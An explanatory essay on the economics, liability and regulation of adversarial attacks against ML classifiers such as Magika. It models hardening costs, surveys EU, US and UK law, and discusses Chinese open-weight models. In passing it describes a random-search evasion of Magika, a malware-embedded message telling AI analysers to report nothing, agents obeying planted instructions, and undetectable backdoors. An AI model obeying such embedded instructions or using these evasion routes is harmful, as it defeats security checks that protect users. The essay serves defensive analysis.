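An attacker hardly needs the gradient when the model is public, as Magika is. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* describes an attacker who tests random changes and keeps the best one. At 6 milliseconds per test, one processor core could try all 391,680 single-byte changes in about 40 minutes. Ten rounds would take less than seven hours and require no queries to the target.

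### Why successful evasion leaves few records

When an attack on a filter succeeds, the filter logs the file as harmless. If the malware later does damage, investigators will look for the program and the person who opened it, and may never ask why the filter let it through. Even with the file, they cannot easily tell a calculated change from a lucky guess. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain which it was in their 100 phishing pages, and that the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attackers.

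The sample also left out the most successful attacks. It included only pages the detector was unsure about, but a good adversarial example tends to make the detector confident that a page is harmless.

Companies that discover an attack have little reason to publicise it, and until recently had few places to report it. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) announced the first version of a website for sharing reports of AI incidents, which opened in September 2024.

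If one successful evasion in 1,000 is discovered, recognised and published, 3,000 successful evasions would still have a 5% chance of leaving no record ($0.999^{3000}\approx 0.05$). The lack of records is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Defenders do find other kinds of attack meant to stay hidden, though, so very large-scale calculated evasion would probably have left more traces by now.

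### A break-even calculation

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, ask how much accuracy an organisation should give up for a hardened model. Let $A$ be the accuracy of the ordinary model, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks and $z$ the accuracy lost by hardening. An ordinary error costs $c_n$ and a successful attack costs $c_a$. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the hardened model is wrong about attacks only as often as it is wrong about anything else. The expected costs per input are then

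$$\text{ordinary: } c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p,$$
$$\text{hardened: } c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z).$$

Hardening saves $c_a\,p\,(A-z)$ on attacks and adds $c_n(1-p)z$ in ordinary errors. Setting these equal and writing $k=c_a/c_n$ for the relative cost of a successful attack gives

$$z=\frac{k\,p\,A}{1-p+k\,p}.$$

If all errors are equally harmful, $k$ is 1 and the formula becomes $z=pA$. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, hardening is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by at most 0.95 percentage points. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 48 points. The paper's simplified equation for the general case leaves out a factor of $z$, but its result for equally harmful errors is correct.

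These are the limits for a model with 95% accuracy, in percentage points:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an error | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 48 | 94 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 8.6 | 86 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.94 | 48 |
| 0.001% | 0.00095 | 0.095 | 8.6 |

For small values, the limit is roughly $A$ times $k$ times $p$, so an attack that is 100 times rarer but does 100 times as much damage justifies giving up about the same amount of accuracy. The largest limits should not be taken literally, because users would switch off a filter that lost 48 points and was wrong about more than half of all inputs. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats every ordinary error as equally harmful, however many there are.

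Raff and colleagues treat the cost of training separately. They estimate that training a robust model can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as training an ordinary one. If hardening costs $D$ in total, it pays for itself after

$$N=\frac{D}{c_a\,p\,(A-z)-c_n(1-p)\,z}$$

inputs, provided the bottom line is positive. Suppose the online marketplace pays £100,000 to harden its gun classifier and loses two points of accuracy. An ordinary error costs it £1, a gun on sale costs £100, and one listing in 1,000 is an attack. It needs about 1.4 million listings to recover the money. A site with ten million listings a year would do so in about seven weeks, but one with 10,000 a year would need 137 years.

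### How well the assumptions hold

Most integrators do not know $p$. The version of the paper that Raff and colleagues presented in 2025 at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, recommends carefully checking a random sample of the model's decisions to set an upper limit on $p$. If an integrator checks 3,000 inputs and finds no attack, it can be about 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.1%. That would be enough to decide whether to harden if all errors were equally harmful. But if an attack does 100 times as much harm as another error, hardening could still be worth up to 8.6 points, and the integrator would have to check about 300,000 inputs to bring that figure below 0.1 points.

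The attack rate can also change quickly. A rate measured while nobody knows how to fool a model is a poor guide to the rate in the week after somebody publishes a method, as Skylight did with Cylance. If attacks rise from 0.01% to 1% of inputs, the equal-cost limit rises a hundredfold, but the integrator may need months to train a hardened model. Hardening can also lower the rate, because attackers may move to easier targets, so seeing few attacks afterward doesn't mean the money was wasted.

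Hardening never stops every attack. If a share $s$ of attacks still succeeds against the hardened model, the break-even point becomes

$$z=\frac{k\,p\,(1-s)}{1-p}.$$

If costs are equal, 1% of inputs are attacks and half of those attacks still succeed, the largest accuracy loss worth accepting falls from 0.95 percentage points to 0.51. An attacker who can keep trying further raises $s$, the share of attacks that succeed despite hardening. Adversarial training did not protect Magika against larger changes, so $s$ was close to 1 and almost no loss of accuracy would have been worthwhile. Scrambling the input reduced accuracy only slightly, so even rare attacks could justify it.

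The calculation also compares only two options, but an integrator may have a cheaper third. Suppose a rule outside the model, such as sending suspicious attachments to several scanners, stops 90% of attacks. Hardening can then prevent losses only from the remaining 10%, so the equal-cost limit falls from 0.95 points to about 0.1. Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to eight published cases. They suggest that the Shanghai tax office should have registered people in person and issued them cryptographic keys. They consider the attack on Proofpoint's filter low-risk because other parts of the filter still worked.

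Raff and colleagues generally call white-box evasion "impractical" because an attacker would first have to steal the model, and somebody who has broken into a company has easier ways to harm it. They make an exception for Cylance, where they call robust machine learning one of the only viable options, because antivirus companies sell their products to home users and anyone can take the model apart. The same reasoning applies to public components. An attacker can get the model from a public website without breaking in, which is a reason to harden it, or at least to keep a private version.

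Their low estimates for other attacks are judgements, and events have not always matched them. They put the rate of poisoning near zero, although spammers had repeatedly tried to poison Gmail's spam filter. They also doubt that stealing a model is worth the effort when an attacker could build one. According to MITRE, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy abilities of its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 queries per account, so a limit of 1,000 per account might not have stopped them. But Claude is a leading language model, and few organisations would spend as much to copy a spam filter.

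### What AI agents do to the attacker's costs

The sceptical argument depends on the cost of skilled work, which AI agents reduce. Berlin argued that attackers have to write a tool that produces many varied attacks, but agents are good at writing and testing software. They can also adapt a published attack to a new file format or defence, which used to take a specialist.

In the airport example, using an agent could change which attack an attacker chooses. The head-on pattern cost £5,000 to design and about £2,100 in flights for each success, while the bird-like flight cost £4,500 in total. If an agent could design the pattern for £500, that attack would cost about £2,600 and become the cheaper one. Even a drop of a little over half in the design cost would be enough. Agents would not reduce the price of the drone or the risk of arrest, so attacks on physical systems have a minimum cost that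 attacks on file filters lack.

There is still little direct evidence of attackers using AI agents to search for adversarial examples against classifiers. None of the 18 incidents in MITRE's first 66 cases describes this. In the closest cases, attackers used AI for related work. ProKYC, a tool that researchers found on sale in 2024, makes false identity documents and matching selfie videos, so a buyer needs no skill in fooling face checks. LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in 2025 and attributed to the Russian state-backed group APT28, uses a language model to write its commands on each infected computer. The commands can vary, which may make the malware harder to detect. Another program from 2025 contained a message instructing AI systems that analyze malware to report that they had found nothing. The message did not work on the models that researchers tried, but its author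 evidently expected AI systems to read the file.

Agents also make simple attacks easier. If an agent can produce a thousand different phishing pages in an afternoon, a phisher may have even less reason to study the detector. Calculated evasion becomes more attractive only if the effort it requires falls faster than that of the alternatives, or if defenders block the alternatives first. Defenders of well-protected services seem likely to do so, because the same agents help them find and fix ordinary software bugs, while a fragile model stays fragile until somebody replaces it.

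Defenders can use agents to attack their own models too. In guidance added in July 2026, MITRE recommends automation for varying inputs and replaying attacks at scale, and human testers for attacks designed around a particular system. Automated testing lowers the cost of finding a weakness, but an integrator who repairs it must still accept more computing, lower accuracy or both.

### Which systems each argument fits

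The sceptics' advice suits a company that keeps its model private, retrains it often and runs it behind several other checks. It also suits systems where a wrong answer does little harm, such as a file browser that uses Magika to choose icons, and systems that criminals can attack more easily in other ways. Raff and colleagues give the example of hospitals, where ransomware already earns criminals more money for less effort than fooling a model would. A small company in this position should usually fix its passwords and software updates first.

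Hardening is easier to justify when the attacker can download the model, controls the input completely and gains a lot from one wrong answer. Raff and colleagues single out governments, banks and suppliers whose models many customers build on. Gmail also met these three conditions while it ran the public copy of Magika, and its other defences had already made simple attacks harder.

Hardening is also easier to justify for a large service, which can spread the cost over billions of inputs. A small company that runs the same public model faces the same attack but has far fewer inputs to spread the cost over. It will usually do better to add a rule or a second scanner, unless the maintainer publishes a hardened version it can download.

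## Who is responsible for the weakness: the maintainer, the integrator or the operator?

Suppose a drone with a printed pattern gets past the airport's alarm and hits an aircraft. The maintainer of the public detector never promised that it would resist attack. The contractor that built the detector into the alarm delivered the accuracy it had promised on photographs of drones. The airport, which operates the alarm, may not have known that it contained a public model. All three could have done something to prevent the accident, but none was clearly responsible for doing so.

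European law gives most of the responsibility to the integrator, although the main duties do not apply yet. Elsewhere, the official texts are mostly advice, and many are about producing documents rather than building a system that withstands attack.

### What open-source licences disclaim

Maintainers usually publish under a standard licence, often the MIT licence or the Apache License 2.0, which covers Magika. Under both, users get the software "as is", with no promise that it works or suits any purpose, and the maintainer accepts no liability for damage. The Apache licence also makes users "solely responsible for determining the appropriateness of using" the software.

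Maintainers have good reason to disclaim warranty and liability. A student who gives away a model does not know whether others will use it to sort holiday photographs or to guard a runway, and could not afford to compensate everyone who might misuse it. The Apache license lets anyone who redistributes the software sell a warranty at their own risk, so an integrator who wants a warranty can pay someone to provide it.

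A licence disclaimer is a poor warning because the same words cover hardened and fragile models. Magika's paper warns that attackers might fool it, but an engineer who read only the licence would have seen the same disclaimer that accompanies thousands of other tools.

The licence also applies only between the maintainer and the people who use the software under it, so it does not release the contractor from its promises to the airport or from its duties under the law. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer even if the defect lies in a free open-source component. Anyone who gave the component away outside the course of a business is not liable. As adopted, the directive gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law.

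### Is fragility a vulnerability?

An integrator who is responsible for a component needs to know about its faults. For ordinary software, much of this information comes from CVE, a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability a number. A useful record lists the product, the affected versions and the version that fixes the problem, as the record of the Transformers flaw did.

Fragility does not fit this form well. In March 2020 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to software flaws, published a note about classifiers that learn by *gradient descent*, the standard method of adjusting a network's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. The note called their susceptibility to adversarial examples a "vulnerability in the algorithm", which an attacker who can interact with the model can always exploit. Exploiting it took from seconds to weeks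 of ordinary computing time.

CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training and testing together with ordinary layers of defence around the model, especially for security tools, which routinely receive hostile inputs. The note lists no affected products, and nobody notified any vendors. Its severity score is 0 only because the fields that determine it are blank.

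The note's formal definition is too strong if read literally, because it seems to let the attacker change the label however small the permitted change to the input is. The linear gun detector and the certified detectors described earlier can withstand small enough changes. A warning that covers every network under every limit does not help an engineer decide which network to replace.

Records about single products have been more useful. The 2019 note on Cylance's antivirus software gave a date after which versions were no longer vulnerable. CVE-2019-20634 covers the attack on Proofpoint's email filter. In both cases, researchers had found a repeatable attack on a finished security product.

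This is also what one would expect from the CVE programme's 2024 rules, which define a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a particular product, and as conditions that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Gmail's policy is to keep malware out, while Magika only identifies file types. On this reading, the attack on Gmail exploited a vulnerability in Gmail, but the same weakness in the downloaded model is a limitation until someone builds a filter on it. This distinction is defensible, but it means that a CVE record about one company's filter may never reach the other companies that built on the same model.

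Patches can also mislead integrators. A CVE record could accurately have listed Magika's next version as the fix for the outsider's altered file, and an integrator would probably have concluded that the model was safe. Integrators who rely on vulnerability databases can expect to learn about bugs in loading code but very little about fragile models.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires *high-risk* systems to withstand outsiders who try to alter their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The requirement covers only this legal category, which includes AI used in hiring, policing and the safety of some products. The article explicitly calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, tampered pre-trained components and adversarial examples. Because it names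 pre-trained components, an integrator cannot disclaim responsibility for a downloaded model.

The article requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no figure and leaves the measurement methods to later work. The best hardened CIFAR-10 model classifies about three quarters of images correctly under attack, and nobody can yet tell from the law whether that would be appropriate for, say, a medical scanner. A system's instructions must declare its accuracy. Under Article 13 they must also describe the robustness and cybersecurity that the makers tested, so a buyer should get more than an accuracy score on clean inputs.

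The EU AI Act's vocabulary can mislead engineers, because researchers use "adversarial robustness" to mean resistance to attack, while the Act deals with errors and faults under robustness and puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues compare the legal terms with the research literature and find shortcomings in these provisions. They wrote the analysis partly to help the people drafting technical standards.

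Under the EU AI Act, the *provider* must ensure that the system complies. The provider is the organisation that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, which is usually the integrator when the system contains an open-source component. The operator, which the Act calls a *deployer*, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions, assigning people to oversee the system and monitoring how it works.

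An integrator can also become the provider of a system that someone else made. Suppose a contractor turns an image tool meant for sorting photographs into a safety component of a gas network. The contractor then takes over the provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, which includes amendments from July 2026. The tool's original provider must supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes".

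That is the information an integrator needs most, but the original provider can avoid the duty to provide it by clearly specifying that nobody may turn the tool into a high-risk system. A separate rule requires component suppliers to agree in writing with the provider on what information and help they will give. People who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page, which explains the purpose of the exemption, encourages these maintainers to publish model cards and similar documents. Model cards may not be enough, since Magika's did not mention attackers.

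Article 15 does not apply to many security systems. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* quotes a broader exemption for open-source AI systems, which ends if someone puts one on the market or into service as a high-risk system. Gmail's malware filter is probably not high-risk either, because under another recital, components used only for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

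The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), narrows the category further. A safety component must now be meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and the provider determines that purpose. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or automation do not count. Two companies could therefore install the same fragile classifier and have different duties because they described its purpose differently. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own laws, and the EU plans to add requirements matching Article 15 to those laws later.

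### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most products with software, whether or not they are high-risk. Manufacturers must take care that third-party components, including open-source components that nobody sells, do not compromise a product's security. Manufacturers who find a vulnerability in a component must report it to the maintainer and deal with it in the product. If they write a fix, they must share it with the maintainer. They must also keep a bill of materials.

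A model's fragility seems to be a vulnerability under the Act, which defines the term as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. Products must have no known *exploitable* vulnerabilities when they reach the market, meaning those that an adversary could use effectively under practical operating conditions. On a strict reading, a company could hardly sell any product in which attackers can reach a neural network. A looser and more plausible reading lets the manufacturer argue that the rest of the system prevents attackers from using the weakness. The manufacturer would need the kind of whole-system test described earlier, because a score for the model alone could not support that argument.

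Maintainers have much lighter duties. The Act creates a category of *open-source software stewards*, organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. Stewards must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help to develop, but they do not have to harden it. Authorities cannot fine them for failing to meet these duties. A student who publishes a model for free, outside any business, has no duties under the Act.

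A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it could weaken Article 15 if authorities accept declarations about encryption and software updates as proof that a model resists adversarial examples. However, under a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers of high-risk AI should consider adversarial attacks and data poisoning in their risk assessments.

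Most of these duties lie in the future. The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives the new dates, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Articles 15 and 25. These are the main dates, with those for the Cyber Resilience Act as lawmakers adopted them in 2024:

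| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Report exploited vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 September 2026 |
| Resist attack: stand-alone high-risk systems (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 |
| Secure products and their components (Cyber Resilience Act) | 11 December 2027 |
| Resist attack: high-risk systems inside products such as medical devices (AI Act) | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market get further relief. Cooley explains that a company may keep selling a type of high-risk system that was lawfully on sale before the deadline, and takes on no new obligations until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage repairs, because if replacing a fragile model with a hardened one counts as a significant change, the company has to meet all the high-risk rules, while a competitor that keeps its existing model does not.

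### Medical devices, cars and industrial plants

The US Food and Drug Administration first issued guidance on off-the-shelf software before adversarial examples were a widespread concern. *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices*, last revised in 2023, holds manufacturers responsible for their devices even though they cannot control how others develop the software. It recommends that they document what the software is, why it suits the device, how they tested it and what happens if it fails. A public image classifier could pass such a review on its accuracy on clean inputs alone. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices comes closer to requiring resistance to attack, because it lists evasion and poisoning among the threats that manufacturers should address, but it too only makes recommendations.

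Carmakers use separate standards for AI safety and cybersecurity. *ISO/PAS 8800*, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including harm from a model's errors. *ISO/SAE 21434* covers attacks and has manufacturers check whether an off-the-shelf component meets the security needs of its intended use. A printed pattern that hides a stop sign from the model is both a safety and a security problem, but both teams could easily miss it if the safety team tests for fog and the security team looks for intruders in the car's computers.

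The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses borrowed components more directly. Under it, developers and "system operators", a term that covers many integrators, should design AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. A system operator who chooses a poorly documented or poorly secured component should justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add protective measures and share this documentation with users. If the marketplace had followed the code, it would have had to explain in writing why it let an untested classifier decide which listings went live. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical standard, EN 304 223. Both are voluntary unless a contract or a law makes them binding.

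*Operational technology* means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. They advise operators to ask suppliers which products contain AI, to keep people in charge of safety decisions and to make sure the plant can run if the AI fails. Asking suppliers would help an operator who does not know that a product contains a model. The guidance does not oblige suppliers to harden their models, but hardening is less necessary if the plant can run safely without them.

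### Chinese open-weight models

Some American politicians would rather exclude certain maintainers. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report with 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and creating a bill of materials for AI. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* adds that the chairs want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on such models.

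In the foreword to their report, the chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China (2026) fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. American carriers bought its products because they were cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace Chinese equipment. The chairs argue that AI models will be harder to remove than radios, because companies can adapt and rename them and pass them on inside other products. Anysphere, for instance, built its coding model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

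Open-weight models are already widely used. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 60% of OpenRouter's American usage, and most of those models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much.

The chairs' main concern is the models' origin. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, the investigation focused on where the models come from, their data and training, whether their makers copied American models, and how companies acquire them. A buyer can have these concerns without evidence that a model is easy to fool. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor, Anysphere's coding platform, plans to explore phasing out Chinese models because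 of "geopolitical risk". No robustness test could confirm or remove that risk.

Origin does matter for tampering, because a skilled developer can hide a backdoor that no feasible test will find. The buyer of a critical system therefore has to ask who trained the model and whether they can be trusted. The chairs likewise warn that Chinese models' security properties may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Uren calls this part of the report "a bit handwavy" and replies that AI systems from anywhere may have risks that are hard to detect. That is fair mathematically, but a government may still have reason to think some developers are more likely than others to plant a backdoor.

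The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, reported in June that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads. In August, CNAS (2026) wrote that one DeepSeek model had complied with every request from US government testers for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The August result concerns misuse by the model's own user, and a model that refuses to write malware may still mislabel an altered file. Neither finding provides much evidence about Chinese image classifiers or file classifiers.

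A component's country of origin is a poor guide to its robustness. Magika was made by an American company and was still easy to fool. A power company that replaced a fragile Chinese classifier with an equally fragile American one would satisfy the proposed ban but remain just as easy to attack.

Companies' precautions also address the two concerns differently. Airbnb said that it uses only a limited number of Chinese models and runs them through approved American service providers, according to the Reuters story *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* in Hindustan Times. This helps keep customers' data out of China, but a model responds to an adversarial example in the same way on any server. DoorDash told the committees that it checks model files against their hashes, allows only secure formats and treats the models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted.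 This last precaution helps against both fragile and tampered models from any country.

In the same story, published two days before the House report, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. The Chinese Embassy in Washington responded that Beijing opposes politicising trade and technology. In Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, the telecommunications analyst Xiang Ligang argued that disclosure would let political pressure override commercial considerations. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who supports the House report, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to get a lower initial cost. His complaint applies equally to an integrator who picks an unhardened American model because it is free.

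In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution pointed out in July that a general ban on Chinese models could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech because the models are freely available online. Chan and Daniel Remler of CNAS thought it more workable to discourage government suppliers from using Chinese models and to publish findings about security risks. These findings would help an integrator more than a list of forbidden countries, provided the testers also attacked the American models that companies would use instead.
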